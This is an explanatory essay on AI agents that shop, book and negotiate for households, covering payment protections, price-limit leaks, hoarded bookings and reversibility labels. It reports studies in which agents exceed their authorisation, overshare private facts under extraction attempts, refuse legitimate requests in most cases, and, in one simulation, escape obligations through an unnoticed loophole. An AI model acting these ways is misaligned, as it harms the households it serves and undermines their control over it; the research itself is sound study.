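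The cover would matter most for purchases that nobody can return. If an agent with clear instructions bought the $180 flight for the wrong day, American Express could repay the fare and the airline could keep its money, which would make an irreversible purchase compensable. In exchange, American Express would log and store the customer's instructions, an executive told This Week in Fintech.

Kiplinger calls American Express the only credit card provider currently offering such protection, but the company's own launch page describes the cover as coming "in the future" and the specifications for registering agents as still under development. An agent should count on the cover only after checking that it has started and applies to the card in use.

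### Instant transfers and stablecoins

The private seller of the used car is unlikely to take cards and may want an instant bank transfer. In the EU, an instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds. The two main US instant payment systems, FedNow and RTP, treat a completed payment as final. The household's bank can ask the seller's bank to return the money, but the seller can usually refuse.

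Banks in the euro area now have to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer sends the money. The check can catch a mistyped account number, but it won't catch a bad price or the wrong car. If the names don't match, the agent should stop and ask, because the payer may have no claim on the bank if the payment goes ahead despite the warning.

Stablecoin payments, such as those in USDC, have no chargeback. Once the blockchain has confirmed a transfer, the buyer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Some issuers can freeze coins, typically after a legal order or in connection with crime, but none is likely to do so because an agent bought the wrong trail shoes.

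A buyer can restore some protection by using an escrow service, which holds the money until the buyer has received and checked the goods. For an $8,200 car, escrow may be worth the fee, but it still wouldn't release the household from a contract its agent had made.

The agent's choice of payment method can therefore matter as much as the price. Suppose the sofa maker offers a 2% discount, or $48, for paying by instant transfer. If there is a 3% chance that the maker will take the money and never deliver, and a card dispute would recover the money nine times in ten, the right to dispute is worth 3% × 90% × $2,400, or about $65. That is more than the discount, so the agent should pay by card.

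### How much a dispute should count when the agent decides whether to ask

That $65 should not make the agent less likely to ask before ordering the sofa. Asking prevents mistakes that somebody in the household could spot, such as wrong measurements. Ordinary card disputes mostly cover failures by the seller, which nobody there could have predicted from a confirmation screen. The spending-limit formula should therefore normally exclude chargebacks from the recoverable share of the price.

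Chargebacks make an existing right to a refund more reliable. If the hotel promises free cancellation and then keeps the $600, the household has a strong dispute. The agent can therefore treat the refundable rate as somewhat safer when it pays by credit card.

Cover for agent mistakes is different, and the agent should take it into account, but at less than its stated amount. With the earlier figures and no refund, the agent should ask before spending more than $28. If the cover would repay 60% of the price on average, that limit rises to about $69.

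Claims also take time. If each one took half an hour, valued at 50 cents a minute, a mistake would cost another $15 and the limit would fall back to about $32. The $180 flight is well above both figures, so the agent should still ask before buying it.

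## Information that cannot be taken back

If an agent tells a car's seller the most a household will pay, there is no contract to cancel or payment to charge back, and deleting the message doesn't make the seller forget. For this reason, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the least reversible of its five classes of agent action.

### What a price limit is worth to the other side

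Suppose the buyer of a different used car would pay up to €10,000, and the seller would accept as little as €8,000. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no deal, so they have €2,000 to divide. If each knows the other's limit, the standard theoretical answer is an even split, as Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) explain in *Used Car Salesbots?* Here, that means a price of €9,000, at which each gains €1,000.

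Suppose the buyer's agent reveals the €10,000 limit and learns nothing in return. The seller can hold out for €10,000, or a few euros less to close the deal. The disclosure costs the buyer about €1,000 compared with the even split.

Asking the household to confirm just before the agent accepts would be too late to prevent this. The household would see a car it wants at a price within its limit and would probably approve. It might never find out that it could have paid €9,000.

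Other facts can shift the price too. A seller who knows the buyer needs a car by Monday can wait until Sunday evening to make a concession. A seller who knows the buyer has found no other suitable car doesn't have to compete with another offer. But if the buyer has been offered a similar car for €8,800, the agent should say so, because that gives the seller a reason to go lower.

The household can avoid some of the damage by walking away, since the next seller won't know its limit, but it then loses whatever it would have gained by buying this car. Walking away helps less with a landlord, who may remember next year what the household said it could afford.

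### Personal data and trade secrets

A price limit usually stops mattering once the deal is done, but personal data can matter for much longer. A passport number may be valid for ten years, and a medical diagnosis may be sensitive for life. A trade secret, such as a recipe or the design of an unreleased product, is valuable for as long as competitors don't have it.

The law offers different remedies for each, but none makes anybody forget.

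| What the agent revealed | Main remedies | What they leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining information**, such as a top price or a deadline | Usually none, unless the other side had promised confidentiality | The other side can use the fact for the rest of the negotiation |
| **Personal data**, such as a passport number or a diagnosis | A request to erase it, where the law gives that right, and sometimes compensation | People who read it still know it, and copies may survive elsewhere |
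| **A trade secret**, such as an unreleased design | A court order against using it, and damages | The competitor still knows it, and the owner can't make it secret again once it is public |

In the EU, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, but the right has exceptions. For example, a hotel may have to keep its invoices. EU data protection law also doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the household may have no such right against a private individual selling the family car.

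In a confidentiality agreement, the recipient of information promises not to use it or pass it on. The agreement gives the recipient a reason to keep quiet and gives the information's owner a legal claim if they don't. To be compensated, the owner still has to discover the breach, prove it and find a defendant who can pay, and compensation does not undo the disclosure.

A careless agent can also weaken a company's legal protection for its trade secrets. Trade secret law in the EU and the US covers only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. If a purchasing agent sends a new product's drawings to six suppliers without a confidentiality agreement, the company may struggle to show that it took those steps.

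In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a paradox in selling information. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they have it and no longer need to pay.

Suppose a small firm's agent offers to show a manufacturer how to save €50,000 a year on packaging, for a fee of €20,000. The manufacturer's agent asks how it works. If the firm's agent replies that three of the six box sizes are unnecessary, the manufacturer can decline the offer and drop those sizes anyway. If the firm's agent refuses to explain, the manufacturer has little reason to believe in the saving. The firm's agent should therefore ask its principal before answering, even though the answer is free to give and doesn't commit the firm to anything.

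(Software might offer a partial way out. The manufacturer could send an agent to inspect the idea inside a sealed system that deletes everything except a yes or a no. Both companies would have to trust the system, and even the yes tells the manufacturer that a saving exists.)

### How often agents reveal a price limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, ran the experiment closest to the car sale. Language-model agents negotiated over refunds, bills, sales and similar matters in 1,435 simulated scenarios. Each agent was given its principal's limit. The counterparty followed a script, so every agent faced the same behaviour. If an agent stated its limit, the counterparty offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer.

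The 17 models, all with publicly available weights, revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, with a median of 33%. All but one stated the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it, so an agent that obeys a price limit may still fail to keep it secret.

The leaks could look like tough bargaining. In one dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent, which ran on the model with the best overall score, asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree on at least $145. The threat revealed the lowest credit the agent would accept, and it got $145.

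To measure the effect of revealing a limit, Liu used a simple rule-following program that kept its limit secret. On average, it won 70% of the gain available to a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, it won nothing. With the same sentence added, two language models lost about 30% of the available gain, in cases where they reached a deal both with and without it and had not already revealed the limit on their own.

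Liu also gave one model a software guard that blocked unauthorised binding steps. The guard stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it didn't inspect the agent's messages. An agent that asks only before binding commitments can likewise disclose information without asking.

The script was deliberately harsh, though, and real counterparties may gain less from what they learn. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggle with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In trials where only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gain, although theory predicts that the seller will take most of it. In the €10,000 car sale, that would mean a price of roughly €8,600 to €8,840, which is better for the buyer than the even split.

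Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded too much to the other side's ambitious opening offers. If that holds more widely, telling today's software sellers a price limit may do little harm. I would not rely on it when buying a car, because a human dealer knows how to use the limit, and sellers can train their software to do the same.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues got a different result when they trained a small model to earn as much as possible as a seller who knew the buyer's limit. One of their two training methods pushed the average price above that limit, and the buyer, an untrained copy of the model, lost money on the typical deal. Asking the household to confirm before accepting would catch a price above its limit, but not one just below it.

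### Leaks of other private facts

Researchers who study wider leaks mostly use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that matter: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The household's passport number can properly go to an airline that needs it for a booking, but not to the car's seller.

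The leak rates below are not directly comparable, because some count tasks, some count private facts and some count attempts to extract them.

Telling an agent to keep information private only partly prevents disclosure. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 200 simulated negotiations, each with three to seven agents. When the instructions specified what to keep private, GPT-5 still revealed 25% of the private facts at least in part, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed 50.7%. Without those instructions, the figures were 35.1% and 56%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, since the private facts mattered to reaching a deal.

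Agents do even worse when the other side tries to extract information. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a user's assistant planned travel, insurance or a house purchase with a provider's agent that asked plausible but unnecessary questions. Between 37% and 88% of these attempts succeeded, depending on which of seven models ran the assistant.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that involved email, documents and calendars. The agents disclosed something they should have protected in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, with Claude Opus 5 at the low end. The instructions never asked for private facts, but they were worded to make oversharing tempting, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

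On average, the agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time, booking details 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. This is a problem for negotiators, because a deadline or a fondness for a particular car looks much more like a preference than a card number.

An agent can also be too secretive. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models on conversations such as the sale of a used car with a secret minimum price. On fresh test cases, one group of models leaked private facts in 18% of conversations. Another group leaked in only 1%, but failed to carry out legitimate requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes, in 82%. Li has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills, though the result is unfavourable to such products.

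*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in seven smaller models. Models that shared more of what a task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. Leaks rose as much as threefold when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one, which suggests that an agent should keep its conversations short.

### Asking about facts instead of messages

One objection to asking before a disclosure is that every useful message discloses something. A request for a hotel room reveals the dates of a trip, and even a series of offers can reveal a budget. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating Alice's health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950.

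The increases are $250 and $100, so the second is 40% of the first. If the insurer assumes that each further increase will be 40% of the one before, it can add them all up:

2,600 + 250 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ $3,017

The insurer has guessed the budget to within $17 from the agent's offers, although the agent never mentioned it. A confirmation screen would not have helped Alice much, because each offer looked harmless. Adding some randomness to the offers made such guesses 43–50% less accurate in computer-generated negotiations.

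For one large negotiation, the household could still approve every message. Ten approvals at 50 cents each cost €5. If the agent would otherwise reveal the limit a third of the time, if each leak costs €1,000, and if the household catches 60% of leaks, then reading the messages saves about €200 on average. Approving every message would be worthwhile even if the seller could exploit only a tenth of the advantage, but not for a €40 bookcase. A seller with other buyers also may not wait for ten approvals.

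It usually makes more sense to decide once about each kind of fact. For the car, the household might let the agent share viewing times and the payment method, require it to ask before giving out the home address, and forbid it to mention the top price or the deadline. Magentic-UI already shows users a plan that they can edit and must accept before the agent starts, and a list like this would fit in that plan. The list should also name recipients, because an insurer may need a driving licence number that the seller doesn't.

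Such a list is only an instruction, and Juneja and colleagues' results show how weak instructions can be. Fixed code could also check outgoing messages. It would easily stop "€10,000" but might miss "ten grand". A language model could catch the paraphrase, but in tests reported in *PiSAs* (2026), even leading models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content.

The agent can also reveal facts in stages, and ask only when it moves to the next one. A sofa maker can give a rough quote for a sofa "about two metres wide". It needs the exact measurements only when the household orders, and the address only when it arranges delivery. The firm with the packaging idea could first show the results of a trial, then get a signed confidentiality agreement, and only then explain the method.

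A less precise fact is often enough. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' examples, an estate agent needs to know that a family wants room for guests, but not whose parents visit every month or where they live.

The surest protection is to withhold information from the agent, which can't reveal what it never receives. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that Sharma and colleagues describe, restricts the information that reaches the language model. Magentic-UI can do something similar for payments by handing control to the user, who types in the card details.

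The household buying the car could apply the same idea to the price by giving the agent a limit of €9,200 instead of €10,000 and telling it to check back if the seller wants more. If the agent reveals this figure and the seller holds out for it, the household pays €200 more than the even split instead of €1,000 more. If the seller won't go below €9,500, the agent has to ask, and somebody else might buy the car while it waits. The household would also have to keep the agent from seeing any email that mentions the real budget.

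## Who pays when agents cancel and return at scale

Cancelling the $600 hotel room two days before arrival puts the household back where it started, but the hotel has kept the room off the market for weeks and has two days to find another guest. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions ignores the hotel's loss.

Cancelling one booking hardly matters, but an agent that needs no approval for cancellable bookings has little reason to make only one. It could hold five rooms for the same weekend and choose at the deadline, rebook whenever the price falls, or order running shoes in three sizes and return two pairs.

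### The arithmetic for 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 households each need a $600 room, and each household's agent books five and keeps one. The agents make 50,000 bookings and cancel 40,000 of them just before the deadline. Many of those rooms would have been empty anyway, and hotels will rebook others. If one in ten stays empty but would have sold without the agent's booking, the hotels lose 4,000 × $600, or $2.4 million, minus a little saved on cleaning.

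The households gain much less. If choosing late saves each of them $30, they gain $300,000 in total. At these prices, holding five rooms does more harm than good if more than 1.25% of the cancelled rooms stay empty as a result.

The hotels bear the loss first. If they sell 100,000 stays over the same period and raise prices to recover the money, every guest pays $24 more, including those who booked one room and turned up. Some travellers will also have gone elsewhere because the hotels looked full.

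Rebooking is less wasteful. If each agent holds one room and rebooks it once for $70 less, $700,000 moves from the hotels to the households. The same guests sleep in the same rooms, so the only waste is some extra administration.

In the shoe example, if agents place 10,000 orders for three pairs each and customers keep one pair per order, 20,000 pairs come back. At $15 a pair for postage, inspection and markdowns, the returns cost $300,000. If the agents ordered one pair each and 30% didn't fit, the first round of returns would cost $45,000. Where returns are free, the shop pays for them, and customers who keep their shoes probably pay part of the cost through higher prices.

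### What people and simpler software already do

Hotels are familiar with guests who reserve a room, keep looking and cancel if something better turns up. Schwartz calls this "book and search" in *Consumers vs. Revenue Managers?*

The best measurement of rebooking comes from *Cancel, rebook, save*, in which Kmiecik and Antonio analysed about two million reservations at Portuguese hotels and other lodgings from 2022 to 2024. They counted a rebooking only if the same property received a cheaper booking, for the same arrival date and number of guests, within a minute of the cancellation. They consider this timing most consistent with automated systems, though people can also rebook that fast. Services such as Pruvo and HotelSlash already offer automatic rebooking.

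Cancelling a hotel booking and soon rebooking at the same hotel accounted for 0.94% of reservations and cut the price by an average of €67. The share rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out guests who took longer to rebook or moved to another hotel. Some travel agents rebook and keep the savings instead of passing them on to the guest.

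The loss averaged about €0.63 across all reservations. If agents made these swaps ten times as common, it would rise to about €6.30 on an average reservation of €368, which would be noticeable but not ruinous for hotels.

Ordinary cancellations are much more common. Cloudbeds' *2026 State of Independent Hotels Report Reveals Tightening Margins* (2026) puts the 2025 cancellation rate at 21.8% for bookings through travel sites and 10.6% for direct bookings. In Europe, the rate for travel-site bookings made far in advance reached 47.6%, according to figures from Profitroom, another hotel software company, reported by Hotel Speak (2026). These rates include people who fell ill or changed their plans, so they don't show how many guests were exploiting cancellation rules.

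Agents could even reduce no-shows. When a guest forgets to cancel, the hotel doesn't learn that the room is free until the guest fails to arrive. An agent that cancels as soon as plans change would save the guest money and give the hotel time to resell the room.

Bots have also tied up airline seats and restaurant tables. In "seat spinning", a bot starts a booking, holds the seat until the checkout times out, and starts again, so the flight looks fuller than it is. In New York, resellers used bots to reserve tables at popular restaurants. A state law that took effect in February 2025 bars third-party services from offering reservations without the restaurant's agreement.

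The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) estimated that US customers would return 19.3% of online purchases in 2025. It estimated the value of all returned goods, online and in shops, at $849.9 billion. Handling those returns costs retailers only part of that amount. Returns were projected to fall from 16.9% of sales in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *NRF Forecasts Nearly $850 Billion in Returns in 2025* (2025).

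### Whether AI agents do it yet

No published study appears to document AI agents hoarding bookings or returning goods in bulk in real markets. Agents make too few purchases for the effect to show. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, of which agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that traffic from language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights at Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com.

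The nearest evidence comes from *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a simulation in which language models were the sellers, running an online clothes shop. An early version cancelled any open orders without a fine when the simulation ended, and in 478 trials the shop escaped five or more obligations this way. This shows only that such a loophole can go unnoticed until somebody audits the results, not that the models used it deliberately.

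Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026) predicts that agents will hold overlapping refundable bookings and cancel the weaker ones at the last moment. The firm advises companies on agents and offers no data of its own, but its reasoning is plausible. People get tired of comparing hotels, worry about forgetting to cancel and feel awkward about gaming the system, but these limits restrain software much less.

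### Deposits, fees and bans

Sellers have been tightening their terms for years. In 2017, Marriott introduced a 48-hour cancellation policy and Hilton soon tightened its own. Lodging's *The Last-Minute Cancellation Problem* attributes the change partly to travellers who booked several rooms and cancelled late.

Hotels can also ask for money up front. *Bayesian Analysis of Hotel Booking Cancellations* (2025) links early booking to 82% higher odds of cancellation and suggests non-refundable deposits for heavily discounted early bookings. Other hotels charge separately for the right to cancel. Hospitality Today's *Flexible bookings become a revenue driver for hotels* (2026) describes a "Cancel for Any Reason" option from the travel company Hopper, which hotels can offer during booking to earn extra revenue.

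Some shops penalize customers who return items often. In 2024, the fashion retailer ASOS began charging such customers in the UK £3.95 for a return unless they kept at least £40 of the order, and in 2025 it closed some customers' accounts. An agent that orders three sizes every time could lead a shop to close the account that its household also uses for ordinary shopping.

A seller can also ban agents altogether. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United's revised contract treats reservations made by AI agents as improper bookings that the airline will cancel without notice. United's stated reasons are security and federal rules, not cancellations. But in CBS News's *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, an airline analyst said that flight searches cost airlines money and that United undoubtedly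 wanted to avoid the expense of a surge in bot searches. A ban like this also excludes agents that search once and book one seat.

It is less clear how well stricter cancellation terms work. Schwartz cites a pre-pandemic study in which hotels with moderate fees and deadlines performed best, and considers the overall evidence thin. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (2025), a study of trucking, used a model to predict the effect of different penalties because its data varied too little to measure that effect. According to the paper, people give less attention to cancellation penalties than to prices. An agent that reads every term might respond more strongly to the penalties than people do.

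### How free cancellation becomes scarce

Suppose a hotel sells its room for $588 prepaid and wants to earn the same on average from a refundable rate. One in ten cancelled rooms stays empty, as before. If guests cancel 20% of refundable bookings, the hotel loses the income from 2% of them, so it has to charge:

588 / (1 − 0.20 × 0.10) = $600

If every guest held two rooms and used one, half the bookings would end in cancellation. With five rooms each, 80% would.

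| Share of refundable bookings cancelled | Refundable price | A refundable room is worth buying if the chance of cancelling is above |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | $600 | 2% |
| **50%** | $619 | 5% |
| **80%** | $639 | 8% |

A household with a 4% chance of cancelling would buy the refundable room at $600 but not at $619. When households like this one switch to the prepaid rate, those still booking refundable rooms have a higher average cancellation rate, so the hotel has to raise the refundable price again. Eventually it may stop offering free cancellation.

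The irreversible-only rule would then have left agents with fewer rooms they could book without asking. No single household can prevent this by holding back, because its bookings barely affect the price.

Hotels normally overbook to make up for cancellations, but agents could make this less reliable too. A hotel with 100 rooms that expects to lose 20% of its bookings might accept 125. If guests cancel independently, an average of 100 turn up, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. But thousands of agents might cancel within minutes of the same price cut. The hotel could have 30 empty rooms one weekend and too few rooms for its guests the next.

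Prices would become less reliable too. Five bookings for one guest look like strong demand, so the hotel raises its rates and other travellers pay more. When the agents cancel, the hotel lowers its rates, which may set off more rebooking.

### Using a right or abusing it

The household can say that it paid for the right to cancel and is only using it. Hotels change their prices constantly to earn as much as possible, so it seems fair for guests to watch those prices too. Even *Why Cancelling & Re-Booking is Killing Your Revenue*, from IDeaS, which sells pricing software to hotels, concedes that guests rebook because they can and because it makes economic sense.

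A German case from 2016 supports this view for goods. A customer bought two mattresses online, found a lower price elsewhere and asked the seller to match it. The seller refused, so he used his statutory right to withdraw from the purchase. The Federal Court of Justice held that his motive didn't matter, and that a seller could object only in exceptional cases, such as when a customer set out to harm the seller.

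This argument works well for rebooking the same room at a lower price, because the hotel chose to cut the price and still has its guest. It works less well when a household books five rooms for one stay. The refundable rate covers the chance that a guest's plans will change, but this household already knows it will cancel four of the rooms. It gains only because most other guests don't do the same, and it misleads the hotel about how many people are coming.

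Whether the household may do this with hotel rooms usually depends on the seller's terms. Travel sites commonly forbid speculative reservations. Airlines have long banned travel agents from making duplicate bookings and from "churning", which means repeatedly cancelling and remaking a booking to keep a seat without paying. They can charge agencies that do it. If a hotel or travel site enforced a similar term, the household could lose all five rooms the week before the wedding.

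In the shoe example, a shop that advertises free returns and tells customers to try several sizes has little reason to complain when they send some back. A shop that limits returns in its terms has a better case for charging a fee or closing the account.

### False claims that the agent made a mistake

Customers have no such defence when they dispute a purchase they wanted, a practice the payments industry calls friendly fraud. Agents give these customers a convenient excuse, because "my agent bought it by mistake" is sometimes true and hard to disprove.

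Michael Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, points out that shops also lose evidence when an agent places the order. They no longer see the customer's keystrokes, device or location, which help them spot fraud and contest disputes. He adds that it is unclear whether a shop must prove that it delivered the goods as advertised or that the customer consented to the agent buying them. He gives no figures for how often such claims occur, but shops already deal with dishonest customers, and the National Retail Federation classes 9% of all returns as fraudulent. A signed mandate would help an honest shop in such disputes.

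An agent should ask before it files any dispute. The household can withdraw a dispute, but that may not fully reverse it, because the shop often pays a fee even if it wins. The household would also be making an accusation it might not believe.

### Counting open holds and returns

An agent that checks each booking separately will approve five refundable rooms one at a time. Like a cumulative budget, a count catches the pattern. For example, the agent could:

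- hold one booking for each stay and ask before adding another
- rebook a stay once without asking, and only to save at least $20
- ask before ordering anything it expects to send back
- ask about new orders once the household has returned more than a third of its purchases over three months
- cancel an unwanted booking immediately, even if the free period has weeks to run.

The household also has reasons to want a limit. If the agent has a 2% chance of failing to cancel each of the four spare rooms, the expected loss is 4 × 2% × $600, or $48, which is more than the $30 saved by choosing late. A software failure on the night of the deadline could leave the household owing $2,400 for all four.

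A very reliable agent would remove most of that risk, and the household might then approve every extra room. In the earlier example, each extra room saves the household an average of $7.50 and costs the hotel $60. Asking for approval protects the household but does little for the hotel, because the household never sees the hotel's losses.

Protecting the hotel therefore requires a firm cap on the agent as well as a requirement to ask the user. Trusted Agents suggests that travel companies limit repeated cancelling and rebooking. But a hotel can't see the rooms an agent holds elsewhere, and a travel site sees only the bookings made through it. The agent's developer is better placed to count all of the agent's bookings, though it may not want to if its competitors advertise bigger savings.

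Some households have a good reason to hold two hotel rooms, such as a couple who haven't yet chosen between two wedding venues. The agent could ask the household first, then offer each hotel a small deposit that the hotel keeps if the household cancels.

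## Whether agents and software can tell what is reversible

An agent that asks only before irreversible actions must first decide whether each action is reversible. Its language model can make that decision, or the software around the model can look up a label for each tool. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026, in tests that included some purchases but mostly involved files, calendars and simulated customer service.

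### How models react when they can't undo an action

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

The scenarios included 48 matched pairs, each designed to differ in one feature. There were 12 pairs for each of four features: whether the user had requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the user could undo it, and whether other people would see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent can either move a thumbnail to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

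Each model saw every scenario five times. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by between 16.7 and 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna reacted most, and OpenAI's two open-weight models least. No model became more willing to act in any of these 12 pairs, but even Opus didn't change its behaviour in four of them. (That isn't always a mistake, because a model may have a good reason to ask in both versions.)

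The models' behavior depended more on whether the user had requested the action. The rate at which they acted fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points when the request no longer covered it.

These figures are rough. Of the 24 pairs about reversibility or how serious a mistake would be, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The human answers came from three computer science students, whose majority view changed by only 10 percentage points when the action became irreversible, a net change of one pair out of ten usable pairs. The study shows that models respond to irreversibility, but it can't show how strongly they should respond.

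The models varied widely across the 27 purchasing scenarios. The most cautious chose to act 12.6% of the time and the least cautious 77.0%. A household that switched models could go from an agent that holds back from most purchases to one that usually makes them.

A developer also can't learn much from a single score, because an agent can score well by looking for words like "delete" without working out what the user could get back. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule to ask whenever certain risky words appeared. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, although its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

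### Models ask less when they have the tools

A model may be less cautious when it does a job itself than when it judges somebody else's proposal. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and didn't show the model the proposed action. All ten models asked permission less often in the tasks than in their judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 32.5% to 20.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 19.2% to 15.8%.

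The models could always have asked, but the tasks also used a different response format and never mentioned permission, so it isn't clear what caused the drop. Developers should at least test shopping agents with a working checkout rather than a questionnaire.

Another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, tests whether the prospect of harm deters agents. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 reported cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. The tasks covered ten areas, including travel and online shopping. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models.

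In 91 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Harm is not the same as irreversibility, but this result is discouraging for any rule that relies on the model's own sense of danger. Agents also overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

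Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, or the agents that asked may have been more careful anyway. The simulated user also refused every improper proposal, which a real household might not do.

The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled whether to act or ask. They were then right 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. They also made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from simulated retail tasks.

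Those tests supplied every fact needed to apply the policy. If an agent were told to buy only fares that are refundable until 1 June, and were shown each fare's refund deadline, it would probably follow the rule well. On an ordinary travel site, it first has to find the deadline.

### Five classes for an agent's tools

If the model can't reliably judge what is reversible, software could check a label instead. Waghmare and Sufi published a set of labels called Reversibility Classes in November 2026. The examples below apply them to purchases and related steps.

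| Class | What it covers | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing changes | Reading a hotel's terms | Act alone |
| **R1, restorable** | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing the household's own shopping list after saving a copy | Act, then report |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a room with a $20 cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
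| **R3, hard to recover** | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Booking a room that the hotel refunds only if a manager agrees | Ask each time |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Telling the car's seller the household's top price | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
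- The principal can restore that state without anybody else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deliberate disclosure goes straight into R4 because of the third condition, which also excludes nearly every purchase from R1. When the agent books the refundable $600 room, the hotel receives the booking and takes the room off the market, so the booking is R2 at best, even though the household can cancel for free.

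By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks before any action in R2 or above. With that default, a household's agent would ask before every binding commitment. The household would have to set a budget for R2 to let the agent book refundable rooms without asking.

### Disagreements over the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. MCP tools can already carry their own simple labels, which indicate whether they only read information, whether they can destroy something and whether they deal with outside systems.

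Waghmare and Sufi converted those native labels into their five classes, and the result differed from their registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An agent using the native labels would fail to ask about 20 tools that the registry puts in R2 or above, and would ask about 41 that the registry puts below R2.

The native labels also cannot show that an action is compensable, so the two sets of labels differed on all 13 R2 tools in the comparison. This is a serious gap for shopping, where correcting a mistake usually means paying a fee or return postage.

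The registry's labels can't be assumed correct, though. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, and he chose a less reversible class for 67 and a more reversible one for six. The draft had put 31 of the tools in R1, and he agreed about one of them. He left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated because he had too little evidence about how they worked.

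Sufi made most of his ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches, so the review doesn't measure how well independent experts would agree. But it suggests that R1 is hard to apply, even for someone who helped write the definition.

The classes also didn't reduce the number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often their software would have stopped it. On the 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times. A simpler rule that asked before every action that changes anything would have asked 1,895 times. Both would have asked 332 times on the airline runs and 776 times on the retail runs.

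Nearly all actions that change an airline's or a shop's records presumably belong in R2 or above, so the finer classes make no difference at that cut-off. A budget for R2 might have reduced the number, but the replay didn't include one.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that a successful undo can do damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time there were any. Similarly, if an agent books the hotel room, someone in the household adds a cot and an extra night, and the agent then cancels the booking because it thinks it made a mistake, the cot and the extra night could be lost too. Before cancelling a booking, an agent should check that nobody has changed it.

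### Software that searches for a way back

POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo each action and checks any conditions against the current records. This allows finer distinctions than giving each tool one fixed class. For example, POLAR doesn't count rebooking a cancelled flight as an exact undo, because the new booking has a different reservation number.

How much POLAR allows depends heavily on its cut-off. In one logged run, at least one candidate action met the 0.80 cut-off in 36.6% of the airline decisions that had any candidates. At a cut-off of 0.85, the share would have been only 17.6%. Someone choosing between the two cut-offs could not tell which was right for a household.

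POLAR's strict mode, which refuses instead of asking, blocked 1,745 actions in the experiments. In just over half of those cases, it found no acceptable way to undo the action. In nearly all the others, the action had an effect outside the system.

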